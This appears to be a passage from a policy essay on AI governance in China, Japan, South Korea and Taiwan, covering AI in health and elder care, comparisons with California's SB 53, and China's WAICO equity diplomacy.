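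National plans also draw on ideas from local governments. Hope (2025), in *'AI +' Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation*, found that Shanghai applied the "AI+" label to manufacturing and transport in 2019, and Beijing's city government applied it to health in 2020. The phrase did not appear in the national government's annual work report until 2024. By then local officials and companies had spent years learning which uses attracted interest, so the State Council was partly endorsing what they already did.

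### Duplicated projects, counted devices and weak demand

The incentives that make officials act quickly also make them copy one another. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments raced to build data centres to meet regional targets, often without considering the electricity grid or demand. The central government had seen this happen with electric cars, where overcapacity helped push prices down. Fortune (2025) reported that three days after the release of AI Plus, an NDRC official, Zhang Kailin, promised to prevent "disorderly competition" and a "follow-the-crowd" approach. Xi Jinping had warned against excessive local investment in AI the month before. According to Tom's Hardware, he later told ministers that "we must not blindly or recklessly rush in all at once".

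The Five-Year Plan gives the central government more say over where computing capacity goes. That may reduce the waste, but it doesn't change the career incentive for officials. An official who opens a data centre this year can claim the credit now, and a successor may have to deal with it if it stands idle.

Making adoption the main target causes a different problem. Suppose 90 of 100 clinics install a diagnostic program, doctors at 20 of them use it regularly, and it improves diagnoses at five. The adoption rate is 90%, but patients at 95 clinics are no better off. Arcesati makes the equivalent point about industry in *China's next five-year bet on AI*, where output per worker would be a better measure of success than the number of robots installed. Hope quotes a professor at Zhejiang University who considers current attempts to combine AI with other sectors "superficial". Planners have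 some reason to target adoption, since it is much easier to count than benefit and nobody can benefit from a program that no one has installed. But officials may aim no further than the adoption figures on which their superiors judge them.

Weak demand is harder for planners to fix. In the EUCLERA translation, they concede that "effective demand is sluggish", that the gap between strong supply and weak demand is "acute", and that jobs and incomes are under pressure. A factory with too few orders has little reason to buy software that would let it produce more. AI Plus is meant to create demand through new devices and services, but a family worried about losing a job may not want a household robot, and AI that replaces workers would add to that worry. The State Council asks officials to assess risks to employment and to steer innovation towards work that creates jobs. Only a small part of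 the document covers this, but Sheehan thought it significant because he had not seen such a senior document directly address unemployment caused by AI before.

Many local governments are also short of cash. Sheehan cites estimates that their revenue had fallen from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025, largely because they earned less from selling land. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. But he notes that the richest cities, where most AI firms are, had suffered less. Some private money has since returned. Paul Triolo notes in the DigiChina forum that by March 2026 several Chinese chip designers and model developers had listed on stock exchanges, and some large banks were aiming to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30%. This funding helps AI companies more than it helps a county hospital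 that has to pay for the software, train its staff and connect the new program to its old records.

### General laws in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Democratic neighbours have chosen legislation over campaigns, though most of it is light.

| | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | AI Promotion Act, fully in force September 2025 | AI Basic Act, in force January 2026 | AI Basic Act, promulgated January 2026 |
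| Purpose | Better lives and a stronger economy through AI research and use | Rights and dignity, quality of life and national competitiveness | Human-centred AI, rights, quality of life and competitiveness |
| Main duties | The government writes a basic plan; firms cooperate with public policy | Firms give notice of AI use, label some content, manage risks and arrange human oversight | The government classifies risks, revises existing laws and helps displaced workers |
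| Penalties | None | Fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000) | None |
| Social problems named | Crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement; the basic plan adds a shrinking workforce | Harm in fields such as health care, hiring, lending, policing and schooling; deepfakes | Discrimination, misinformation, job loss and damage to the environment |

Japan's AI Promotion Act asks companies to try to use AI to become more efficient and create new industries, which is unusual for a law about a risky technology. The government may investigate cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then offer guidance and advice. It can't fine anyone under this act, although existing laws on privacy, copyright and defamation still apply.

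On 23 December 2025, the cabinet approved the basic plan that the act requires. The plan aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. Japan, too, has set a long-term adoption goal, which is for 80% of the public to use AI. Its planners are responding to a shrinking population and a shortage of workers, which makes care, medicine and robotics natural places to begin.

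Taiwan's legislature passed its law on the same day. Most of the duties fall on the government. The digital ministry must develop a way to classify AI risks, other agencies must bring their own rules into line within two years, and the state must help people who lose their jobs because of AI. The law's list of harms to avoid includes damage to the natural environment, which is in neither California's definition of catastrophe nor Korea's list of sensitive fields. How much protection the law gives will depend on the rules that follow.

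Of these laws, only South Korea's includes fines, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. A firm can be fined for failing to tell users about certain kinds of AI, failing to appoint a legally required local representative, or disobeying an order to correct a violation. Breaches of most other duties, including those on risk management, lead to a fine only if the firm disobeys such an order. Start-ups complained that the law would burden them. Civil society groups complained that it banned no uses outright and did too little for people who never use an AI system but are subject to its decisions, such as rejected job applicants.

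### A diagnostic program and a very large model under two laws

Korea's law classes an AI system as "high-impact" if it could significantly affect, or endanger, human life, physical safety or basic rights, and is used in a field on a statutory list. The list includes energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring, lending, transport, public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. The test in California's SB 53, by contrast, is based on the scale of the harm in a single incident and how the model contributed to it.

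Suppose a developer uses 10^21 computing operations to train a program that looks for lung cancer in chest scans. In Korea, the program looks high-impact because medical devices are a listed field and a missed tumour can kill. The developer must make this assessment itself and can ask the science ministry to confirm it. If the program qualifies, the developer must write a risk management plan, explain the program's results as far as is technically feasible, protect users, arrange human oversight and keep records. Steps already taken under medical-device law can count towards these duties. The developer might argue that the program has little effect because a radiologist makes the final decision. This argument is stronger if the program highlights suspicious areas than if it decides which scans the radiologist sees.

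SB 53 doesn't apply to the program, because 10^21 operations is a hundred-thousandth of the law's threshold for a frontier model. The program's mistakes also wouldn't meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. Missed cancers, like wrongly rejected loans, would build up over many separate cases. A faulty update that led to 60 deaths in one day would pass the casualty threshold, but misreading a scan isn't among the kinds of conduct the law lists.

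Californian patients have other protections. The US Food and Drug Administration reviews much diagnostic software as a medical device, and another state law requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their care.

A general model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and sold as a writing assistant would be above California's threshold, so SB 53 would apply to its developer however customers used the model. Korea's high-impact category depends on how the AI is used. The writing assistant would fall outside that category because drafting letters is not a listed field. If a recruitment company built the same model into a service that ranks job applicants, that service might be high-impact, because hiring is on the list.

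Besides addressing present harm to patients and job applicants, Korea's law has separate safety duties for models above a computing threshold. This counts against the idea that an East Asian government cares about present harm while California cares about disasters. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. The government later set the threshold by decree at 10^26 operations, the same figure as California's. The model in the example exceeds it even if people use it only to write letters.

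The decree adds other conditions, including that the model be among the most advanced of its time and that its risks be broad and serious. When the law took effect, Korean officials reportedly knew of no model that met all the conditions. California's threshold is simpler, and its maximum fine is about 50 times Korea's, so Korea's provision could prove weak in practice. Even so, the National Assembly passed the safety duties for dangerous models in December 2024, nine months before SB 53 became law, and included them in the same statute as protections for patients.

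### Are the plans mainly about growth?

A sceptic could read all these documents as industrial policy, with elder care and health care added to make it popular. For China, much of the evidence supports this. In the EUCLERA translation, planners write that economic development remains "our central task". State media also presented AI Plus as a way to grow the economy, as in China Daily's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025). The State Council set numerical targets only for the spread of devices and agents, not for health, equality or clean air.

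Officials also have career reasons to favor growth. Their assessments cover public services, environmental protection, innovation, stability and political loyalty, but growth has been the most important benchmark for decades, according to MERICS (2026). An official who can fund only one of an AI factory and a diagnostic program for village clinics therefore has good reason to choose the factory.

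But in the same sentence that makes growth the central task, the planners also call a better life for the people the "fundamental goal" of development. How they assign money and responsibility is better evidence of their priorities than a stated goal. Chongqing made a named health authority responsible for the clinics' AI tools. Elsewhere in the Five-Year Plan, the central government promises a higher share of public investment for projects such as primary health care and services for old people and young children. These steps would make little sense if social benefit were only for show, although promised investment is weaker evidence than money already spent.

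Arcesati suggests a reading that fits the documents better. She describes a "techno-solutionist" leadership that sees AI as a solution to almost every domestic problem, from an ageing population to climate change. Such leaders don't need to rank growth and welfare, because they expect AI to deliver both. Even if they are sincere, they could fail patients by assuming that more AI will mean better care and never checking whether it does.

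Security, like growth, also competes with welfare as a motive. Triolo considers the new Five-Year Plan more security-driven than the last, partly because American export controls have made advanced chips harder to get. Hope points out that technologically enhanced "social governance" in China generally means pervasive surveillance. The State Council groups disaster relief with policing and the control of online information in the governance field of AI Plus. A city could meet its adoption target with either flood warnings or facial recognition, and the total would not show which it had used.

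The three democracies' priorities are clearest where social protection would impose costs on companies. Japan chose no penalties, and Korea chose small ones and then postponed them, so industry's interests weighed heavily. But Korea's duties on diagnostic programs and hiring software impose costs on firms the government wants to grow, and a law written only for growth would have left those duties out. Supporters would add that people adopt AI faster when they trust it. If so, the duties may also serve growth.

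Washington, like East Asian governments, puts growth first. Chorzempa finds that China's plan and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan both treat AI as crucial to strategic competition and aim to speed up its development and spread. They differ mainly over the role of the state, which Beijing wants to enlarge and Washington wants to reduce. Social aims are more prominent in the Chinese plan than one would expect from a government interested only in output, but they come second to growth.

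An ageing population makes the two motives especially hard to separate. A program that lets one nurse look after 12 patients instead of eight raises productivity and may relieve a real shortage of staff, but it may also leave each patient with a third less of her time. A government that records only patients per nurse will count the program as a success in either case.

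## Health care and elder care in ageing societies

A labour-saving machine can relieve a staff shortage in one workplace and eliminate jobs in another. Suppose a nursing home needs 30 carers but can recruit only 24. If a machine saves each carer a fifth of her time, the 24 can do the work of 30 and nobody loses a job. In an insurance office with 30 clerks and a fixed amount of paperwork, the same saving makes six clerks redundant.

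Hershock uses this difference to explain the enthusiasm for robots he encountered at the Tzu Chi Forum. An American, he writes, might naturally suspect employers of treating workers as expendable. People at the forum were instead thinking about a future shortage of workers, since more than 40% of the region's population is likely to be over 60 by mid-century.

### Ageing populations and missing carers

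Japan has the largest share of older people among countries with at least 40 million inhabitants, according to Jiji Press' *Proportion of Elderly Population in Japan Hits Record High near 30 Pct* (2026). South Korea is catching up quickly. It has 31 people aged 65 or over for every 100 of working age, and official projections in Korea JoongAng Daily's *3 in 10 Koreans to be 65 or older by 2036* put the figure at 101 in 2066. China is younger, but in 2025 its population aged 16 to 59 fell by 6.6 million while the number of people over 60 rose by 13 million, according to the Bank of Finland's *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (BOFIT, 2026).

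| | Aged 65 or over | Projection | Estimated shortage of care workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 29.6% (2026) | 34.8% in 2040 | 570,000 by 2040 |
| South Korea | 21.6% (2026) | 30% in 2036, over 40% in 2050 | 610,000 to 1.55 million by 2042 |
| China | 15.9% (2025) | Over 400 million people aged 60 or over by about 2035 (323 million in 2025) | Over 5 million within five years |

The Chinese population share comes from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China*, and the projection from Global Times' *China unveils plan to boost eldercare and childcare services* (2026). *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites the Japanese health ministry's estimate of missing carers. The Bank of Korea published the Korean range in 2024. The Chinese shortage figure comes from *缺口超500万，养老护理员队伍建设短板怎么补？* (2026)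 in the Workers' Daily, a national newspaper.

Age alone can't explain why these countries welcome AI. Italy, where 25.6% of people are 65 or over, and Germany, where 24.2% are, are older than South Korea. The US Census Bureau estimates that about 18% of Americans are 65 or over, which makes the United States slightly older than China. The demographic explanation works best for Japan. For South Korea and China, it depends on how fast the population is ageing and on officials planning for 2035 or 2040.

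A shortage of carers also results partly from decisions about pay. In 2017 Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour, only 7% more than the average minimum wage. The government sets the prices that nursing homes charge under Japan's long-term care insurance, so a home can't simply raise its fees to pay carers more. Xinhua's *Who will care for China's aging countryside?* (2026) describes Zheng Qiuping, who washes clothes, feeds residents and works night shifts at a rural home in central China for about 2,700 yuan ($398) a month. Most of her colleagues are in their 50s or 60s. The Workers' Daily found that about a dozen of the more than 150 employees at a home in Zhejiang province were born in the 1990s. One of these younger employees said her family used to tell people she was a hospital nurse.

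Governments could respond to such shortages by paying carers more, admitting foreign carers or helping older people stay in work, and they already do some of this. Japan created a new visa for skilled foreign workers in 2019, and 1.2 million Japanese aged 65 or over work in health care and welfare, according to *Japan’s Senior Cohort Approaches 30% of Total Population* (2026). The Bank of Korea's main proposals were to bring in foreign carers and allow a lower minimum wage for care work. Preferring robots to large-scale immigration is a political choice, even for a government whose ageing population leaves it few easy options.

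American nursing homes struggle to recruit too, so Hershock's explanation accounts for differences between occupations better than differences between countries. Much of the American debate about AI concerns programmers, clerks and customer service staff, whose jobs are already filled. China also has plenty of these workers, and its planners worry about them losing their jobs.

### China's clinics and hospitals

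In November 2025, China's National Health Commission and four other authorities set out how AI Plus should apply to medicine. They want AI to assist with diagnosis and treatment in nearly all primary-level institutions, including village clinics, by 2030 (Xinhua, *Chinese authorities call for broader AI application in health sector*, 2025). They also want larger hospitals to use AI widely to read scans and support doctors' decisions. *Nation aims for AI-fueled healthcare* (Wang, 2025) describes the intermediate goals for 2027, which include reliable health datasets and models specialised in particular diseases.

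In a village clinic, a doctor might enter a patient's symptoms into such a program, which would suggest possible diagnoses and warn if two prescribed drugs interact. It could be most useful where the doctor has little training and the nearest specialist is hours away. The authorities also have commercial aims. MERICS's *Fusion of AI and healthcare shows China is bullish* points out that large-scale use of AI in drug discovery, diagnosis and medical services could help Chinese firms become global leaders in biopharmaceuticals.

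Progress reports mostly measure how much the technology is used. Chinese county-level hospitals carried out more than 68 million remote imaging diagnoses in 2025, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026), which presents the number as a sign of AI's importance to primary care. But a remote diagnosis can mean that a radiologist in the county town reads a scan from a village, which may help the patient a great deal without involving any AI.

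Chinese researchers have also run controlled trials. Pu Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Real-time automatic detection system increases colonoscopic polyp and adenoma detection rates*, randomly assigned 1,058 patients at a hospital in Sichuan to an ordinary colonoscopy or one in which software marked suspicious growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 29.1% of patients with the software and 20.3% without it. This is strong evidence that the software helps doctors find more adenomas. But most of the additional ones were tiny, and few tiny adenomas become dangerous, so the trial can't show how many cancers the software prevents.

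AI performed less well in a second trial. Haotian Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic Efficacy and Therapeutic Decision-making Capacity of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Childhood Cataracts in Eye Clinics*, randomly assigned 350 children at five Chinese clinics to an AI program or a senior consultant. The program diagnosed 87.4% of its patients correctly, compared with 99.1% for the consultants. It was right about whether a child needed surgery in 70.8% of cases, compared with 96.7% for the consultants, but it was about three times as fast. The trial didn't compare the program with a village doctor or with no diagnosis at all, which would be the relevant comparisons for a family with no consultant nearby.

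The closest trial to the government's plan for primary care used much simpler software. In *Learning implementation of a guideline based decision support system to improve hypertension treatment in primary care in China*, Jiali Song and colleagues (2024) assigned 94 practices with about 12,000 patients to continue as usual or use a program that recommended drugs for high blood pressure. Doctors chose appropriate treatment at about 78% of visits with the program and 62% without it. This large improvement in doctors' decisions led to only a small improvement in patients' health. Their systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, ended up less than 2 mmHg lower on average. The program followed written medical guidelines and did not learn from data, so some of what village clinics need may not require advanced AI.

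Observational studies can include many more people. *Large-scale pancreatic cancer detection via non-contrast CT and deep learning* (Kai Cao and colleagues, 2023) tested a program on scans from 20,530 hospital patients. It detected 92.9% of pancreatic lesions, which include cysts and benign growths as well as cancers, and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of people without lesions. These results are impressive because doctors usually find pancreatic cancer too late.

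The value of such a program still depends on who is scanned. Suppose doctors used it on 100,000 people, of whom 13 had pancreatic cancer, and it found 12 of them. It would also flag about 100 people with no pancreatic lesion, so at most one in nine flagged people would have cancer, and the share would be lower after counting those flagged for harmless cysts. If poorer scans at a small hospital raised the false alarm rate from 0.1% to 1%, there would be about 1,000 false alarms for the same 12 cancers. A program that works well at a leading hospital could overwhelm the specialists who receive smaller hospitals' referrals.

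China is also expanding in-person care. In April 2026, officials announced that more medical professionals would go regularly to grassroots facilities and more mobile teams would visit underserved regions, according to the National Health Commission's *Primary healthcare to get shot in arm* (2026). Eligible patients with chronic diseases can get up to 12 weeks of medicine in one visit, which reduces travel and does not require software.

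### "Too fast, too soon"

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, reached Chinese hospitals before much of this planning. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a powerful model that anyone could download and run. By early March at least 300 hospitals were using its models for diagnosis and medical decision support, according to The Star's *DeepSeek’s AI in hospitals is ‘too fast, too soon’* (2025). Hospitals could install the models cheaply on their own servers. The incentives that make Chinese officials adopt technology quickly probably encouraged public hospital managers too.

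Researchers in China objected in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. They warned that the models produce "plausible but factually incorrect outputs" and that relying on them too much could create "substantial clinical risk". They also worried about patients' privacy. One of them, the ophthalmologist Wong Tien-yin of Tsinghua University, told The Wire China that nobody had clearly defined how to train, evaluate, test and monitor an AI model in a healthcare setting.

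A scan-reading program does one job, so researchers can test it by comparing its answers with biopsies. A language model is harder to test because it answers almost any question and its owner may update it soon after the test. Researchers can't learn much from pneumonia cases about how it will advise a pregnant woman with epilepsy. Since 2022, China's rules for online medicine have forbidden AI to replace the doctor or write prescriptions automatically. The rules keep a person responsible, but a tired doctor may still approve a wrong answer that the AI states confidently.

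Some early claims of success were weak. *DeepSeek Deployed in 90 Chinese Tertiary Hospitals* (2025), a comment in a medical journal, credited the technology with a 40-fold increase in the efficiency of patient follow-up. Even if hospitals did save that much time, faster follow-up does not show that patients recovered better. The doctors had asked in their warning for evidence of better recovery, and they were concerned about mistakes that could harm patients now.

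### Care robots in Japan

Japan has been trying to automate care for longer than its neighbours. Since 2013 its ministries have subsidised the development of robots for specific jobs, such as moving a resident from bed to wheelchair. From 2015 the central government also gave the 47 prefectural governments money they could use to help nursing homes buy the robots. A typical subsidy in 2017 paid half the price of a robot, up to 100,000 yen (about $1,000).

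Eggleston and colleagues analysed 2017 survey data from 857 nursing homes, 26% of which had at least one robot. Monitoring devices, which warn staff that a resident has fallen or left the bed, were in 14.9% of homes, and lifting aids were in 7.7%. Most of the robots looked little like humans.

Simply comparing homes with and without robots could mislead, since a home may buy a robot because it can't find staff. Eggleston and colleagues therefore used the prefectures' subsidy plans as what economists call an instrument. Some prefectures planned to subsidise many more robots per nursing home than others, apparently for reasons unrelated to local staffing. If homes in the more generous prefectures were more likely to buy robots and also had different staffing, the robots probably caused the difference.

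By this method, robots increased the number of care workers by 28% and the number of nurses by 39%. Managers of homes with robots were less likely to call staff retention a problem. The robots did not seem to displace carers, at least at this early stage.

All the additional staff were on flexible contracts, which are often part-time and carry fewer benefits. The average home had 42 care workers, about 12 of them on such contracts. Robots roughly doubled that group, which increased the total number of care workers by about 28%. But the survey did not record hours worked. If a home replaced some full-time hours with part-time ones, its headcount could rise without residents getting any more care. The estimated effect on regular staff was negative, but too uncertain to support a firm conclusion.

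The results also call for caution because only about half the facilities surveyed responded, and Eggleston and colleagues couldn't follow the same homes from year to year. Their estimates are also much larger than those from a simple comparison, in which homes with robots had 3 to 8% more staff. The method may have corrected a real bias, or the subsidies may have coincided with something else that helped recruitment. The researchers checked for such differences between prefectures and found no clear ones.

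Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, three of the same economists, followed homes over time in *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*. They found that homes with robots used physical restraints less and had fewer cases of pressure ulcers, the wounds people develop when they lie in one position for too long. Carers also spent more of their effort on tasks that need a human touch. But in a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, Lee and colleagues report that robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls. This may be because some residents try to walk alone when they would once have waited for a carer.

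For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright spent months at a nursing home that was trying out three robots, and found that they created new tasks and saved little labour. Staff gave up on Hug, a lifting robot, after a few days because wheeling it from room to room took too long. They had to watch over Paro, a furry robotic seal meant to comfort people with dementia. One resident kept trying to strip off its fur, and another became so attached that she would not eat or go to bed without it. Pepper, a humanoid, led exercise sessions, but a carer had to stand beside it, repeat its instructions and copy its movements so that residents would join in.

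Wright's evidence comes from one home, but it suggests a less favourable explanation for Eggleston's results, which is that homes with robots might hire more people because the robots create more work. The improvement in retention counts against this, since extra work would be unlikely to persuade carers to stay. The difference between the findings probably has more to do with the type of machine. Wright observed robots that had to handle or entertain people, while the most common ones in the survey were sensors, which can spare carers unnecessary checks on residents at night.

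### Sensors and companions for people who live alone

Chinese care homes have begun to use sensors in the same way. A home in Ningbo has fitted several dozen devices, mostly in the rooms of residents who can look after themselves. Radar tracks their breathing, heartbeat and sleep, and a carer's wristband sounds an alarm if something looks wrong. The Workers' Daily reports that an alarm brought staff to a man with heart palpitations in time to treat him. We can't tell from one rescue how many false alarms there were, or whether staff would have found him anyway.

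In November 2026, four Chinese ministries and agencies issued a wider plan for elder care and childcare. It promotes service robots, exoskeletons and AI agents, but the numerical targets reported by Global Times are for conventional care. Officials aim to make 73% of beds in care institutions nursing beds and to renovate 2,000 outdated public homes by 2030.

South Korea has focused more on people outside institutions. One-person households make up 38% of those headed by someone aged 65 or over, according to The Korea Times' *1 in 5 South Koreans aged 65 and older in 2026* (2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *Living longer, not healthier* reports that more than a million older Koreans have dementia and that 18.5% of older people need help with daily activities. Local governments have handed out thousands of Hyodol dolls, which talk, remind their owners to take medicine and can alert a social worker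 if they detect no movement for a long time. Some also use CareCall, a service from the internet company Naver that uses a language model to phone people and ask how they are sleeping and eating.

Eunkyung Jo, Daniel Epstein and colleagues studied CareCall through observation and interviews with 34 people, including users, operators and developers, in *Understanding the Benefits and Challenges of Deploying Conversational AI Leveraging Large Language Models for Public Health Intervention* (2023). They found that the calls could ease loneliness and reduce the workload of public health staff, but that the open-ended conversation that made the calls pleasant also made it harder to ensure that the system covered the health questions officials cared about. Observation and interviews on this scale can show how people use a service but can't measure how much it reduces their loneliness.

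Comparing people before and after they receive a doll wouldn't show whether the dolls reduce loneliness either. The share of older Koreans who feel lonely fell from 35.9% in 2020, during the pandemic, to 28.3% in 2025. If officials had handed out a companion in 2020, it might have looked like a success even if it did nothing. Researchers would need to give dolls to some people on a waiting list and not yet to others, then compare the two groups.

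Even a chatbot companion that works could be a poor substitute for human visits. If officials treat its daily call as a reason to send fewer visitors, an isolated person may talk more but spend less time with other people. If social workers use the call to decide whom to visit first, the same technology could bring people together. How a local government uses the time it saves therefore matters as much as the quality of the chatbot.

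### Silicon Valley's route to better health

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* describes a different route to better health, in which AI does biology itself, from designing experiments to inventing new methods. He expects this AI to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and to run in millions of copies. He suggests it could achieve in five to ten years what human biologists would have done in 50 to 100. He thinks this could bring treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and prevent Alzheimer's disease.

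He thinks that a small number of broad discoveries, such as the gene-editing tool CRISPR, account for much of medical progress, and that talented researchers could have made many of them years earlier. More intelligence would therefore lead to more such discoveries. He accepts that cells grow at their own speed, that data may be poor and that clinical trials take years. But he argues that trials are often slow because the drugs barely work, and that trials would show the value of a very effective drug sooner.

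If Amodei is right, general AI capability could do more for elder care than any robot, because a country that prevented Alzheimer's would need far fewer carers. He wrote in 2024 that such AI might arrive as early as 2026 but could take much longer. Even if it arrived in 2026, the main benefits would take another five to ten years, which means between 2031 and 2036. By then, China expects to be short of more than five million carers. A ministry can't leave those posts empty while it waits for a cure, but it could reasonably pay for both carers and research now.

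Silicon Valley's hopes and fears about AI both rest on the forecast that very capable AI will arrive soon. An AI that could invent a new treatment for an infection might also help someone design a dangerous pathogen. People who expect such AI soon therefore have a reason to prioritize finding cures and preventing catastrophes over software for township clinics.

Silicon Valley companies are already building AI for medical research and health care. Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to a Silicon Valley company, built AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and so helps researchers look for drugs. Two of its scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets people connect their medical records to the chatbot, and Anthropic released tools for hospitals and insurers. These launches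 are evidence of commercial interest in health, but not yet of benefit to patients.

OpenAI also took part in a study that resembles China's plan for its clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 Nairobi clinics run by Penda Health, a Kenyan company. Some clinicians had a program that used an OpenAI model to check their decisions and warn them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Patients' reports of how they felt afterwards did not differ significantly. OpenAI had an interest in the result, but the study was much larger than most evaluations of language models in ordinary clinics. It also shows a San Francisco company working on a problem that East Asian governments are said to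 care about more.

A capable model does not automatically help the person using it. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked them what might be wrong and what they should do. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the descriptions directly. People who used the same models identified one in less than 34.5% of cases, which was no better than a control group who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Users left out important details and did not always recognise the right answer among the model's suggestions.

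Companies have since replaced the models in that experiment with much better ones, whose questions may also be better. The result still gives reason to doubt that more capable models will be enough to bring cures and good care, and it applies to Chinese clinics as well as to American chatbots. A village doctor is more likely than a patient to know which symptoms to mention, but she may have only five minutes per patient and no specialist to ask when she disagrees with the program.

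## Equity within and between countries

When Chinese diplomats talk about equity in AI, they usually mean fairness between countries, while American critics of the technology usually mean fairness between people within one country.

Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, urged governments meeting in Shanghai to help the Global South, the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, with capacity-building: the training, computing and institutions that let a country use and govern AI. Without such help, he warned, AI could create "new historical injustice". *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026), from the same conference, criticises an "unfair distribution of power" and calls for "equal rights, opportunities and rules for all countries". A few countries have most of the chips, the best models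 and most of the seats in the bodies that write the rules, and China wants other countries to have more of all three.

Translation hides some of the difference. Official translators write "just and equitable" for *gongzheng heli* (公正合理), but *heli* ordinarily means "reasonable". *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (Zhao, 2026) reports on a Chinese white paper on global governance that has the same English phrase in its title. An American who associates "equity" with race or sex could easily misread the phrase.

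A case from health care shows the American meaning of equity most clearly. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined a program that chose which patients should get extra help. The program predicted how much each patient would cost and used that as a measure of illness. Because American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. Distributing votes or chips more fairly between governments would not help these patients, because the inequity is within one country.

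Americans also argue about who will own the wealth that AI produces. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected AI to move income from workers to the owners of companies and land. He proposed taxing companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult citizen. His plan covered only Americans, though workers in other countries could lose much of the income that AI displaces.

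Reducing inequality between countries can increase it within them. Suppose 60% of people in a rich country use AI, while in a poor country 20% of city dwellers and no villagers do. If half the poor country's people live in cities, its average is 10%. An aid programme that raises use in the cities to 60% but doesn't reach the villages lifts that average to 30%. The gap between the two countries falls from 50 percentage points to 30, but the gap between the poor country's cities and villages grows from 20 points to 60.

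### From a Chinese initiative to a new organisation

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Its central claim is that all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. It calls for a stronger voice for developing countries and opposes technological monopolies and exclusive groups, which is evidently a complaint about American restrictions on chips. It also covers fairness between people and says developers should avoid bias by ethnicity, belief or sex.

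In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese-drafted resolution on AI capacity-building without a vote. More than 140 countries co-sponsored it, including the United States. That March, China had co-sponsored an American resolution that also asked governments to close digital divides. Neither resolution is binding, but the two governments were at least able to agree on the wording of a promise to poorer countries.

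Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asks leading AI countries to help others through infrastructure, joint laboratories, training and shared datasets. It promotes open-source software, which anyone may use and adapt, and asks governments to remove algorithmic bias and protect the digital rights of women and children. But it sets no budget or deadline. China also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the July 2025 conference where it released the plan.

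Twenty-nine countries, including China, signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. At the conference that opened the next day, UN secretary-general António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

Xi announced three pledges for the following five years:

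- 5,000 places for people from developing countries in AI training and seminars
- centres for applying AI, to be set up with six regional groups: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, the Arab League, the African Union, the Community of Latin American and Caribbean States, the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and BRICS
- access for 30 countries to MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system

The training pledge is modest, at 1,000 places a year. Divided equally among the 134 members of the Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the UN, it would give each country about 37 places over the whole period. That many well-chosen officials could help a small ministry in Lesotho a great deal but would make little difference to Indonesia's schools. Xi didn't specify whether a place means a two-week seminar or a year of study. The centres could have a larger effect if they come with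 computing power, but he gave no figures for them.

### Who joined, and who decides

RIA Novosti's *Россия и КНР создали организацию по сотрудничеству в области ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, South Africa, Indonesia, Malaysia, Kenya, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Serbia among the original signatories. Five more governments, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, signed in Beijing on 31 July, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By 12 August there were 38 signatories.

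Japan and South Korea have not joined WAICO, and Taiwan could hardly do so, because WAICO is a body of states and its host, China, denies that Taiwan is a state. Japan and South Korea both belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group formed in December 2025 to protect AI supply chains. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 they signed the group's latest declaration, which promises joint action against smuggled technology and "economic coercion". Asked about the declaration, a Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. The State Department had said when Pax Silica was founded that it was not meant to isolate anyone. East Asia therefore has no common position on fairness between countries, and WAICO is evidence only about China.

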